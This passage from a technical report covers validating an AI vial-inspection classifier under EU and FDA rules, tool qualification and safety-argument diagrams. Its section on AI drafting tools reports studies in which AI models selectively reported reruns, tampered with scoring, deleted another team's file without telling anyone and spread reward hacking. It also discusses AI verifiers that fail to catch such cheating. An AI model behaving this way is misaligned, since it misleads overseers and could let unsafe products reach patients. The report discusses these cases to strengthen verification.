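| Test data | Reasons for selection, labels, exclusions, access records and number of uses | No separate item |
| Problems | Every deviation, failure or unused item of test data, with an investigation and a justification | Issues found, and how the company resolved or justified them |
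| Model behaviour | Features behind decisions, and confidence scores where applicable | No separate item |
| Conclusion | Approval of the results, after a review of the features | Statement that the software is acceptable for its use |
| Responsibility | A process expert answers for the criteria and helps with the plan | Who tested and when, with review and approval when appropriate |

FDA illustrates its list with a spreadsheet that collects and graphs data on faulty products. The tester checked that users could create, read, update and delete an analysis, and found that typing text into a numeric field caused an error. The manufacturer restricted the field to numbers and repeated the test, which passed. The sample record gives the tester's name, the date, the deviation and the conclusion in about half a page. It gives only one version number, 1.2, so a reader can't tell whether that identifies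 the spreadsheet before or after the fix.

A record like this is adequate for a low-risk spreadsheet. For an image classifier, "passed" means little without the number of vials, the number of misses and the threshold that the company set in advance. If the manufacturer sees a sensitivity of 97% and then decides that 96% is enough, the test could not have failed. (Sensitivity is the share of defective vials that the classifier rejects. Specificity is the share of good vials that it accepts.)

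The choice of metric can hide poor performance as much as the pass mark can. The draft suggests accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, as a metric. If one vial in 1,000 is defective, a program that accepts every vial has an accuracy of 99.9% and a sensitivity of zero. The draft also suggests sensitivity, specificity and a confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of true condition and verdict. For the vial line, the confusion matrix is the most useful because a reader can calculate accuracy, sensitivity and specificity from it.

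The draft's rule that a model should at least match the process it replaces is hard to verify with a small test. Suppose the company tested its human inspectors on 60 vials containing glass particles and they caught 57, or 95%. The 95% confidence interval for their true sensitivity runs from about 86% to 99%, so a classifier at 96% could be better than the inspectors or clearly worse. A sensible comparison would use several hundred vials and test the inspectors and the classifier on the same ones.

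ISPE's preferred criterion would be "equivalent or higher" performance, but it pointed out that introducing AI may change the process so much that no direct comparison is possible. For example, a new station might spin each vial to set particles in motion, whereas the inspectors had held vials still against a light. However, a baseline is missing only when nobody performed the task before. Here, the company could still run the same defective vials through both processes and compare how many each one missed, since the miss rate is what affects the patient.

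### Subgroups

A classifier can have a high average sensitivity and still perform poorly on the defect that matters most. Suppose a test contains 1,400 vials with cracks or badly seated stoppers and 95 with glass particles. The classifier catches all 1,400 and misses 14 of the 95. Its overall sensitivity is 99.1%, which would meet a 99% criterion, but its sensitivity for glass is only 85%.

Draft Annex 22 therefore asks companies to divide the inputs into subgroups where applicable, for example by verdict, site, equipment, material, or type and severity of defect. The test data should include every subgroup, with enough examples in each to calculate the metrics with adequate statistical confidence. Acceptance criteria can differ between subgroups, so a company could set stricter criteria for detecting glass than for detecting a scratched cap.

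The draft also says that test data should represent and "expand" the full sample space of the intended use. ISPE objected that an auditor might read this as requiring exhaustive testing, which is impossible for photographs, and proposed "relevant common, rare, and edge case scenarios" instead. The objection is fair and ISPE's wording is clearer, but it leaves the company to decide which rare cases are relevant. The reasons for selection, which the draft asks companies to document, would therefore matter more.

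### How many defective vials a test needs

The draft does not define "adequate statistical confidence" or give a sample size, but the company can calculate one. Suppose it wants to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity for glass particles is at least 0.99, and it will accept no misses.

If the true sensitivity were exactly 0.99, the chance of catching *n* defective vials in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The company needs enough vials to bring that chance down to 5% or less:

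0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

It therefore needs 299 vials with glass particles. Testing each of five defect types against the same criterion takes 5 × 299 = 1,495 defective vials. The 60 vials in the earlier test report are far too few, because a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.99 would detect all 60 more than half the time.

A test that allows no misses can also fail good models. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.999, which is a tenth of the maximum miss rate, would still miss at least one of 299 vials about a quarter of the time. Across five defect types, it would probably fail the test for at least one. The company can reduce this risk by testing more vials and allowing one or two misses, as long as it sets that number beforehand.

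| Misses allowed per type | Vials per type | Vials for five types | Chance that a 0.999 model passes one type | Chance that it passes all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 1,495 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 2,365 | 92% | 65% |
| 2 | 628 | 3,140 | 97% | 88% |

In every row, a model exactly at 0.99 has about a 5% chance of passing the test for one defect type. Testing more vials makes the manufacturer less likely to reject a good classifier, without weakening the protection for patients.

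These calculations assume that each vial is an independent sample of the defects that will occur on the line. Ten photographs of each of 30 vials give 300 images but far fewer than 300 independent trials, because a particle that is hard to see in one photograph will probably be hard to see in the others.

Real defects are also scarce. If one vial in 100,000 contains glass, the line must fill about 30 million vials to produce 299 with glass in them, which takes 69 days of continuous running at 300 vials a minute. Someone would then have to find those vials without relying on the classifier. A manufacturer will therefore usually have to make defective vials on purpose, and the report should explain why the artificial particles resemble real ones in size, shape and position. The draft advises against using test data or labels from generative AI, including generated images of glass, and calls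 for full justification of any use.

Labelling errors also affect the count. If one of the 299 "defective" vials is actually clean, a correct "accept" is counted as a miss and the model fails. Under the draft, test data should be labelled through a process that ensures a very high degree of correctness, which may involve several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. The company should also keep the test data and, where relevant, the physical test objects. If a vial has been kept, someone can open it to settle a dispute about its label.

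### Repeated attempts

Suppose the classifier's true sensitivity is exactly 0.99 and it fails its first test. The developers make a small change that doesn't help, collect 299 fresh vials and try again. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of success, so over ten attempts the chance of at least one perfect score is

1 − (1 − 0.0495)^10 ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. The report of the successful attempt would contain no false statement. A reader who saw it alone would think the evidence much stronger than it is.

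For this reason, draft Annex 22 says the company should record which data it has used for testing, when, and how many times. If the company used fresh vials for each attempt, the entry for each test set would show a single use, so the reviewer needs the entries for all the test sets, not just the last one. The record should include tests that a supplier ran before delivery if the company relies on the supplier's result.

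A company that expects to need several attempts can set a stricter test from the start. If it wants the total chance of a false pass over ten attempts to be at most 5%, it can limit the chance on each attempt to 0.5%. Each attempt then requires 528 vials with no misses, instead of 299.

Reusing the same test set is a different problem. After a failure, the developers can look at the vials the classifier missed and adjust the model until it catches them. The next score will be better because the model has learned those vials, so it will not show how the model handles others.

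### Keeping test data independent

Draft Annex 22 devotes five clauses to preventing this. Data for the final test must not have played any part in development, training or tuning. The company can collect it after development ends, or set it aside from a larger pool before training starts. In the second case, the developers must never have had access to it. The company should keep it in one repository with access control and an audit trail, and keep no copies elsewhere.

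The same physical object should not appear in both training and final testing unless its features are independent. For example, if developers trained a classifier on a photograph of a cracked vial, they should not use another photograph of that vial in the final test.

Staff who have seen the test data should not work on training the same model. If an organisation is too small to separate these roles, someone who has seen the test data may work on training only together with a colleague who has not.

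ISPE accepted the principle but proposed deleting everything except the sentence that states it, because the detail "may be very difficult to apply in practice". In a separate comment, however, it proposed keeping the access controls and merging them with the clause on staff. The first proposal would remove what an inspector can check, such as a log of who opened the folder before the test. A statement that the data was independent is harder to verify. ISPE makes a better point in suggesting new names for the draft's "validation" and "test" steps, since both words have other meanings in GMP.

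Independent test data can still share a flaw with the training data. Suppose a laboratory made all the vials containing glass particles in one afternoon and closed them with grey stoppers, while the good vials had red ones. The company splits the photographs at random, restricts access to the test set and follows every clause on independence. The classifier learns to reject vials with grey stoppers and gets a perfect score on the test set.

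Following the draft's section on explainability could catch this. During testing, the system should record which features contributed to each decision, using heat maps, SHAP or LIME where applicable. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each part of an input influenced the output. Reviewing these features should be part of approving the results. A heat map that highlighted the stopper in every "glass" photograph would show that the model was relying on the stopper. Reassuring heat maps are weaker evidence, since they show that the model used the right part of the image for these vials, but not that it will find smaller particles in others. Rerunning the test with the stoppers swapped would be more convincing.

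If the classifier uses confidence scores to mark some vials as "undecided", the test plan has to state how to count them. If 12 of the 299 defective vials are undecided, leaving them out reduces the sample to 287, and a perfect score on those gives slightly less than 95% confidence. Counting them as caught is reasonable only if a person will examine undecided vials and will find the defect. The company has to choose the rule before the test, because afterwards it will know which choice produces a pass.

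### Scripted and unscripted tests

The American and European texts differ most on how to test and what proof to keep. In scripted testing, someone writes the test cases in advance, and a person or program carries them out. In unscripted testing, the tester does not follow written instructions. FDA's examples include error guessing, where testers use their knowledge of past failures, and exploratory testing, where they design each test based on what they have just seen.

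FDA accepts both scripted and unscripted tests and ties the choice to risk. It considers software to pose a high process risk when a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Software that decides whether a product is acceptable, with little or no human review, generally belongs in this group. Manufacturers may consider scripted tests or a mixture of the two for high-risk software, and unscripted tests alone for lower-risk software. FDA adds that unscripted testing may sometimes suit a high-risk function better, so these categories are not fixed.

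Under draft Annex 11, test evidence should consist of executed test scripts and, where relevant, screenshots. Plans, protocols and scripts need approval, and scripts should be detailed enough for another person to repeat the test correctly. The draft also emphasises testing functions such as access rights, calculations, audit trails, alarms and recovery from backup, as well as boundary tests at the edge of a permitted range and negative tests with wrong inputs.

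A company has good reason to use scripts when it wants to make a numerical claim. A sensitivity test needs a fixed sample, procedure and pass mark, or the calculation of 299 vials is not valid. A script also lets an inspector compare what the company expected with what happened, without relying on the tester's memory or judgement.

A test script can only check for failures that its author imagined. A tester free to experiment at the vial line might try a wet vial, two vials that touch, a fingerprint on the glass or a particle hidden behind the label. Writing a script for each idea would take longer than trying it, and most would reveal no fault. Detailed scripts for low-risk functions take time that the company could spend looking for serious faults.

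The two approaches work well in sequence. If the tester finds that the classifier accepts wet vials with glass in them, the company can add a hazard and a requirement, then write a scripted test with enough wet vials to measure the problem. This would also satisfy clause 9.5, under which a test without a requirement does not count. A company that wants to rely on unscripted tests alone could invoke clause 2.3 of the draft, which permits alternative practices if the company has proved and documented that they give at least the same level of control. That standard is demanding, and the company would have to show an inspector that it had met it.

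FDA recommends using system logs, audit trails and other software-generated data as evidence, rather than paper, screenshots or copies of results the software already holds. Reviewers can search a log and use a program to count the misses in it, while 1,495 screenshots from a test of 1,495 vials would be of little use. FDA also asks manufacturers to consider whether digital records are accurate, reliable and authentic. Manufacturers need assurance that the test tool works as well.

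Screen dumps are still useful because they capture what the operator saw. A log may record that the software raised an alarm even though another window covered it on the screen. If the requirement is that the operator sees the alarm, a screen image is more relevant evidence. The draft's "where relevant" can be read to allow this, so a company that supplies both markets could use logs for the vial counts and images for the few requirements that concern the display.

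### Technical documentation under the AI Act

Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will also have to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps can use a simplified form. If EU product law also covers the product, as with a medical device, the provider prepares one set of documents for both sets of rules. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation* adds that the documents must demonstrate compliance and give authorities and outside assessment bodies the information they need to judge it.

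The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which cover most of the traceability chain, including the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the training data's origin, main characteristics, labelling and cleaning, the testing procedures and test data, and relevant changes over the system's life. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system, which would be difficult if it reported only accuracy on the vial line.

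Annex IV requires, among other items, test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. Taken literally, this means a provider that made ten attempts would need ten signed reports. If authorities read the phrase that way, it could be a stronger safeguard against selective reporting than a count of data uses. Annex IV does not set a sample size, a minimum performance or a rule on who may see the test data, so a provider could complete every heading after testing only 60 vials.

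### Machine-readable evidence

Most companies keep this material in documents and spreadsheets, which people must compare by hand. A structured file would let a program check the links. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes using OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed OSCAL to describe security controls and their assessment results. FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services, requires it.

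The proposal adds 16 properties to OSCAL for AI. Some specify parts of the test, such as the metric, the comparison and the threshold. Others link the test to a risk, the treatment of that risk, an objective and a policy. Three more record why the threshold is defensible, what remaining risk the company accepts and whom it consulted. For R-12, the file would include the minimum sensitivity of 0.99 and a link to hazard H-03. It would also include the reason for choosing 0.99, an explanation that a spreadsheet matrix often lacks.

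The accompanying software runs alongside the developer's code. It records fingerprints of the data and the model file, a list of software components, and details of the computing environment, then calculates each metric and compares it with its threshold. If a metric fails, the software can log the failure, issue a warning or stop the run. It also creates an open item for someone to resolve. Because the software produces the evidence during the run, nobody has to reconstruct it later for an auditor.

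Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the system on two models. They ran five checks on one of them, a credit-scoring model trained on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. It failed the age check because the ratio between age groups' rates of favourable outcomes was 0.286, below the threshold of 0.50. The software recorded the failure as a risk and opened an item for it. Reweighting the data by gender reduced the gender gap in the model's decisions to 0.012, with an accuracy of 0.795, but did not fix the age problem.

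The gender check on the training data required a ratio of at least 0.80, and the paper's results table gives 0.818, a pass. However, the text gives favourable rates of 27.68% for men and 35.16% for women, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The error may be in the writing rather than the software. According to the paper, the output files conformed to the official OSCAL format, but a format check would accept either number. Someone has to recalculate the ratio from the data to detect the discrepancy, and the stored fingerprints help by confirming that they have the right data.

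The second trial used a downloaded model that marks 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. Without any change to the model's code, the software produced 37 rows of results, split by patients' age and gender, and listed 47 software packages beneath the main one. The paper gives no figures for how well the model performed. The fingerprint identifies the downloaded file but not the scans used to train it, so a hospital would still have to get that information from the developer.

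These trials show that the software runs on two different kinds of model. They did not involve auditors or regulators, so they can't show whether anyone would find errors faster or accept the files as evidence, and the paper acknowledges that official recognition is a separate policy step. It also discloses that Cilla Ugarte founded the company that maintains the software. One of its legal links wrongly places the CT model under Annex III of the AI Act, although medical devices fall under Annex I, and a program that checks whether each control cites an article would not detect this error.

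The most immediate benefit for the vial manufacturer would be finding outdated evidence. Before each batch, a short program could compare the fingerprint and threshold of the model on the line with those in the latest test report. If an engineer had installed version 3.3 overnight, the program could stop the batch before the first vial reached the camera.

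## Validating the tools and relying on their vendors

The program that stops the batch could be wrong. If it reads the fingerprint from an old settings file instead of from the model on the line, it will find a match every morning, and version 3.3 will run anyway. The audit trail would not reveal the mistake, because it would record the false "match". Weaknesses in a tool can affect its output, so a company has to decide which of its tools need validation too.

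Test T-31 could go wrong in a more serious way. Suppose a test tool reads the classifier's log, counts how many of the 299 vials with glass particles have the verdict "accept", and marks the test "passed" if there are none. The tool counts only entries that read exactly "accept", but the classifier writes "accept (late)" when that verdict arrives late, as it did for three of the 299 vials. The classifier therefore missed three vials and failed the test, but the signed and time-stamped report records zero misses.

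Replacing the classifier with a dummy program that accepts every vial might not expose this fault, because a dummy that responds immediately never writes "accept (late)".

### How FDA decides what a tool needs

FDA's guidance on computer software assurance applies to device makers, so suppose for now that the camera and classifier inspect components for an infusion pump. The manufacturer first determines whether it uses each piece of software directly in production or the quality system, or only to support them. Automated inspection and maintaining quality records are direct uses, while test tools and general record-keeping count as support. Email, accounting, networking and backup software generally fall outside the validation requirement.

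The amount of validation needed can differ between functions of the same program. In one of FDA's examples, a manufacturer uses a commercial spreadsheet to record the time and temperature of a curing process. Assessing the vendor and installing the spreadsheet correctly may be enough for this use. If the manufacturer adds formulas that calculate statistics for monitoring the process, it may have to validate those itself.

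Next, the manufacturer considers whether a failure would foreseeably compromise safety. The failure doesn't have to be likely; a power cut counts, for example. The risk depends heavily on whether anything would catch the failure before it did harm. FDA compares two resource-planning systems that order materials and deliver them to the production line. With one system, a qualified person checks the materials before use, so the manufacturer rates the risk of a mix-up as intermediate. The other system checks the materials itself, with no person involved, so the manufacturer rates the risk as high.

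This rating determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. For a high-risk function, the effort should match the possible harm to the patient. In FDA's worked examples, that means a detailed test protocol, a result for each test case and a dated signature. For a supporting tool, the manufacturer may need only its evaluation of the vendor and its installation or configuration records, because tests of the production software often also test the tool.

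Two of FDA's examples concern tools that help produce test evidence. One tool records how a user operates a production system's interface and turns the recording into scripts for testing later versions. The manufacturer rates it as low risk because it runs in a separate test environment and a failure would only disrupt work and delay updates. But the tool could also miss a step, and the resulting script might then pass a faulty screen without delaying anything. The low rating is reasonable for a screen that cannot affect safety but would be harder to defend for one that displays alarms.

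The other tool simulates peak load on a cloud system that stores production data, and its results go into the validation package. FDA does not consider the tool the system of record for those results, because it does not change the production system's code or add data to it. FDA recommends a "least-burdensome approach" to ensuring that the tool works. This saves paperwork, but the evidence still depends on the tool working correctly. If it simulated 50 users when the tester had asked for 500, the results would be wrong.

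The tool that marks T-31 as passed is also supporting software, which FDA generally places outside the high-risk group. However, a false pass could put a classifier that misses defects into production, where nobody checks its verdicts. Another of FDA's examples suggests a stricter rating. In it, the manufacturer of a program for analysing quality data treats the functions that fetch the data as high risk, because bad data could hide a safety problem. By the same reasoning, the test tool's pass-or-fail function is high risk unless something else would catch its errors, while the function that formats the report is not.

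Craven (2025) reports in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that industry had questioned the guidance's inclusion of life-cycle tools, which similar international guidance leaves out, and that FDA did not address some concerns about validating particular kinds of tool.

### The schemes for cars and aircraft

Car and aircraft engineers use more formal schemes. Makers of medicines and medical devices don't have to follow either one, but both help in thinking about the T-31 tool.

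Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, a company rates each tool on two scales. Tool impact is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunction could not introduce a safety-related error or leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the company has high confidence that something will prevent or detect a wrong output, TD2 if its confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise, as Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* explains. Together, the ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL). At TCL1, the company can use the tool without further work. At TCL2 or TCL3, according to Siemens, it has to qualify the tool by producing further evidence that the tool is reliable enough for this use.

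The T-31 tool is TI2 because it can hide a miss. If nobody checks its count, its detection rating is TD3 and its confidence level is TCL3. If the company compares the tool's count every time with one that a separately written script makes from the raw log, it can argue for TD1 and therefore TCL1. Spot checks are of limited help, because a reviewer who looks up 30 of the 299 vials at random has only about a 27% chance of picking any of the three that the classifier missed.

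DO-330, aviation's standard for qualifying software tools, has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5 (Validas, *What Is Tool Classification?*). According to Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the level depends on the tool's potential impact and on how critical the aircraft software is. A tool that writes code for the aircraft could insert an error, so it may need TQL-1. A tool like the one for T-31 could only fail to detect an error, so it would normally need TQL-5. It would need TQL-4 if the company relied on its results to skip other checks on the two most critical classes of software.

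According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that uses mathematical proof to look for errors in code, qualifying the program would require its developers to document what it should do and where its coverage ends, plan how to verify it, and set up a process for reporting and resolving faults. They would also need controls to ensure that engineers use the qualified version. Each release that changes what the program can do might require another qualification.

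| Scheme | Nobody checks the T-31 tool's count | An independent script checks every count |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | High risk for the pass-or-fail function; detailed tests of the tool | Lower risk; vendor records and light testing may be enough |
| ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3; the company qualifies the tool | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1; no qualification |
| DO-330 | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the result replaces other checks on highly critical software | No qualification, because the company verifies the output |

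All three schemes have lighter requirements for a tool when the company independently checks its output. For a tool as simple as this one, writing a second script to check its output is probably less work than qualifying the first.

The company can also test the tool with planted failures. It could make four copies of a log with no misses, then change one verdict to "accept" in the first, change one to "accept (late)" in the second, delete a vial from the third and leave a verdict blank in the fourth. The tool should not pass any of them. The tester needs a full list of the verdicts that the classifier can write, and has to get it from the classifier's specification or code, because a rare verdict may not appear in any log the tester has seen.

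### What a vendor's documents can replace

Most companies buy their tools, and many vendors supply a validation package with requirements, test scripts and results. Under clause 9.9 of PIC/S's draft Annex 11, a company may use a vendor's documents for part or all of its validation. The company remains fully accountable, and should consider whether the documents cover its installed version and its own way of working, or whether it should repeat some of the tests.

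| Vendor's document | Work it can save | What the company still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for standard functions, such as electronic signatures | Repeating those tests | That its own version and settings match the ones in the tests |
| Requirements specification | Writing one from nothing | That the requirements fit its process; it then approves and controls the document as its own |
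| Certificate for quality or security management | Part of an assessment of the vendor | That the tool does the job the company bought it for |
| Summary of changes in a new version | Finding out what is different | Whether the changes affect its intended use |

A vendor could run 400 tests on the T-31 tool and pass them all without using the words "accept (late)", because those words come from the company's classifier. A certificate is even weaker evidence that the tool suits a particular log, because it covers how the vendor works, and a well-run vendor can still sell a tool that is wrong for that log.

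Clauses 7.1 to 7.5 of the draft set out what a company should do when it relies on vendors and service providers. It should audit the vendor or assess it thoroughly, in proportion to the risk, and monitor a service provider against agreed performance targets. Staff at the company's own site should be able to produce the documentation and explain it, with the vendor's help if necessary. An inspector might ask them, for example, why the tool counts misses as it does. The contract should provide for audits and for support during inspections, and should let the company keep control of its data if it leaves the vendor.

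FDA accepts that a manufacturer may not be able to audit a software vendor on site. It suggests other sources of evidence, including certifications, independent reports on the vendor's controls, documents on how the vendor develops and tests its software, and a list of the software's components. The manufacturer can also examine the product's data-protection features, such as audit trails and access controls. For some lower-risk functions, FDA says the vendor's own work may be all the assurance the manufacturer needs.

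### Hosted tools that change unseen

A vendor that hosts a tool can change it without the company installing anything. FDA describes a hosted project-management system that updates automatically. For every update to the functions listed in the service agreement, the vendor sends a summary of the changes, the tests and their results. The manufacturer assesses the effect on its own use, does any testing that the risk requires, and keeps a record. Under the draft Annex 11, the contract should also settle how the provider releases new versions and whether the company can test them first.

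This works if the provider reports every change that matters. The provider of a language model might retrain it, edit its hidden instructions or add a filter under the same product name. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-330 lets a company reuse a qualified tool without requalifying it only if the company can show that the tool's version, operating environment, requirements, life-cycle data and qualification level have all stayed the same. A company using a hosted model usually could not show this, because the provider holds the necessary information.

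The company can look for changes by sending the model the same questions every morning and comparing the answers with approved ones. If a change spoils 1% of answers at random, 100 questions have a 63% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance requires 299 questions, by the same calculation that gave 299 vials for the sensitivity test. Some answers will vary by chance, so a new answer doesn't prove that the provider changed anything. A contract that fixes the model version for a stated period is better protection, if the provider offers one.

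### AI that drafts requirements, tests and reports

Some tools now include language models that draft requirements, test scripts and validation reports. Device makers usually have to keep validation reports as records, and FDA counts maintaining a quality record as direct use, so this drafting may not count as mere support. FDA has also sent a warning letter to a manufacturer, Purolea, over its reliance on AI-written documents.

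An ordinary tool usually makes the same mistake every time it is given the same input, so a planted failure can expose it. A language model's mistakes are less regular, and its fluent text makes them harder to spot. The model may also leave out something the reader needs to know.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a clear case of this. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method, and compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen. On the fairest comparison, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

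Both write-ups gave a better impression of the work than the transcripts did. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the metrics. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully.

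A report on T-31 that described only the last of ten attempts would mislead in the same way. Epoch's result comes from one difficult research task, so it does not give an error rate for validation reports. Newer models' work still needs checking, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

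How often an AI agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of this. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, two of Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% and 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

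At these rates, an agent preparing 400 test records would cheat on about 3 with the best model and about 251 with the worst. The real numbers could be very different, because preparing test records may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. Neither Epoch nor Gray Swan tested assurance documents, although other researchers have run experiments on AI-written safety arguments. Still, a company that buys a drafting tool should find out which model it uses and treat a change of model as a change to the tool.

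### Pairing AI with an independent verifier

One proposed remedy is to let AI produce the work and have a separate verifier decide whether to accept it. In Tan's version, the company first divides a workflow into units. For each unit, it records the requirement, the verifier, and what happens if the evidence is insufficient. The verifier may be a program with fixed rules, a statistical test or an authorised person.

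Tan tried this on the structural analysis of a section of aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI model wrote the program that generated the part's geometry, and the result entered the analysis only after passing 23 fixed checks. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same on a finer calculation grid. Tan had required that evidence in advance, so the stress criteria went to an engineer for judgement instead of counting as passed. This was a single trial by the framework's own author, and it doesn't show how many errors the method would catch in regular use.

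For the T-31 report, a short program could recount the vials and misses from the raw log and reject any draft with different figures. The program should also take the list of test runs directly from the test bench. If the agent supplied the list, the agent could leave out nine failed runs, and the program would find nothing wrong with the tenth.

A second language model can read the whole report, but the evidence on using one as the verifier is mixed. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming tasks that were easy to cheat on, and found that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that AI judges and human inspectors can both be unreliable, and instead builds known loopholes into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This method is similar to the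 planted failures for the T-31 tool and has the same limit, since it covers only the loopholes someone thought to plant.

Two models may also make the same mistakes. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated, and that those of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even across providers. Suppose the drafting model makes an error in 40 of every 1,000 reports. A checking model that misses 10% of those errors would let 4 through. If it misses 60% because it tends to make the same mistakes as the drafting model, it would let 24 through, even though it might do very well on average at catching other errors.

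Rejecting a bad draft may not stop an AI agent from producing another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A regulated company may need to keep rejected drafts as records, but it can store them where the drafting agent has no access.

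Human reviewers are fallible too. Tan cites research in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. A reviewer who reads the agent's justification before the log may therefore do worse than one who starts with the log.

Errors in the requirement itself are the hardest to catch, because a verifier can only compare the work with the requirement it is given. Suppose an AI tool drafts R-12 and writes "2 mm" instead of "0.2 mm" for the smallest glass particle. It then drafts a test with 2 mm particles, and the classifier detects all 299. The recount gives the same total, the trace link is correct and a second model finds no inconsistency. To notice the error, someone has to go back to hazard H-03 and consider how small a piece of glass can hurt a patient.

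## How safety-argument diagrams are built and where regulators ask for them

If requirement R-12 gives the wrong particle size, the test, the trace link and the recount can all be consistent with it, because none of them records why that size was chosen. A safety-argument diagram has a place for that reason, between a claim and its supporting documents.

### The elements of GSN

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the usual notation for these diagrams, originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is version 3 of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation for safety engineers, published in 2021.

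| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a sentence that can be true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded sides | Information that limits the claim or defines its terms |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
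| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The reason for including or wording a goal, or for choosing a strategy |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond beneath | A claim whose supporting argument is missing on purpose |

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements of the diagram. A SupportedBy link has a solid arrowhead and runs from a goal to a strategy, a solution or another goal, or from a strategy to a goal. An InContextOf link has a hollow arrowhead and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows must not form a loop, since a goal would then support itself.

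A strategy cannot link directly to a solution, so every item of evidence sits under a goal that states what the evidence shows. A goal must be a statement that readers can judge true or false, so a topic such as "Glass particle testing" would not be valid.

Contexts and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath the element they are attached to, while a justification applies only to that element. An author who draws two sub-goals under a goal is asserting that the goal is true if both sub-goals are. As SCSC points out, using GSN does not make that assertion correct, so the reader still has to judge it.

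### A diagram for the vial classifier

A small part of the argument for the vial classifier could look like this.

| Element | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Classifier version 3.2, with a rejection threshold of 0.70, is acceptably safe for inspecting clear vials on line 4 | Top of the diagram |
| Context C1 | Intended-use document, version 2 | G1 |
| Strategy S1 | Argument over each hazard that a wrong "accept" can cause | G1 |
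| Assumption A1 | The hazard list is complete | S1 |
| Goal G2 | The classifier rejects at least 99% of vials that contain a glass particle of 0.2 mm or more | S1 |
| Justification J1 | The company's medical assessment set 0.2 mm as the smallest particle to catch | G2 |
| Goal G3 | The classifier rejects at least 99% of cracked vials (undeveloped) | S1 |
| Strategy S2 | Argument from a test on unseen vials and the integrity of its record | G2 |
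| Justification J2 | A classifier below 99% would catch all 299 vials less than 5% of the time | S2 |
| Assumption A2 | The 299 vials are independent and resemble defective vials from the line | S2 |
| Goal G4 | The classifier rejected all 299 vials with glass particles in test T-31 | S2 |
| Solution Sn1 | Test report T-31, 20 October 2026 | G4 |
| Goal G5 | Nobody altered the model, the threshold or the results of test T-31 | S2 |
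| Solution Sn2 | Audit-trail review AR-12, 21 October 2026 | G5 |

The traceability matrix already contains the hazard, the requirement, the test and the result. The diagram adds the reasons the result supports the requirement, and the assumptions behind those reasons. If the company had tested only 60 vials, the matrix would still have shown a test with no misses. But whoever wrote J2 would have had to state that a classifier just below 99% would catch all 60 more often than not, and a reviewer would probably have objected.

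J1 would help a reviewer catch the mistyped particle size, because they could compare the "2 mm" in G2 with the medical assessment. A2 is the weakest part of this argument, since the company made its defective vials on purpose. A reviewer could ask the company to turn A2 into a goal and support it, for example by comparing the artificial particles with glass from past complaints.

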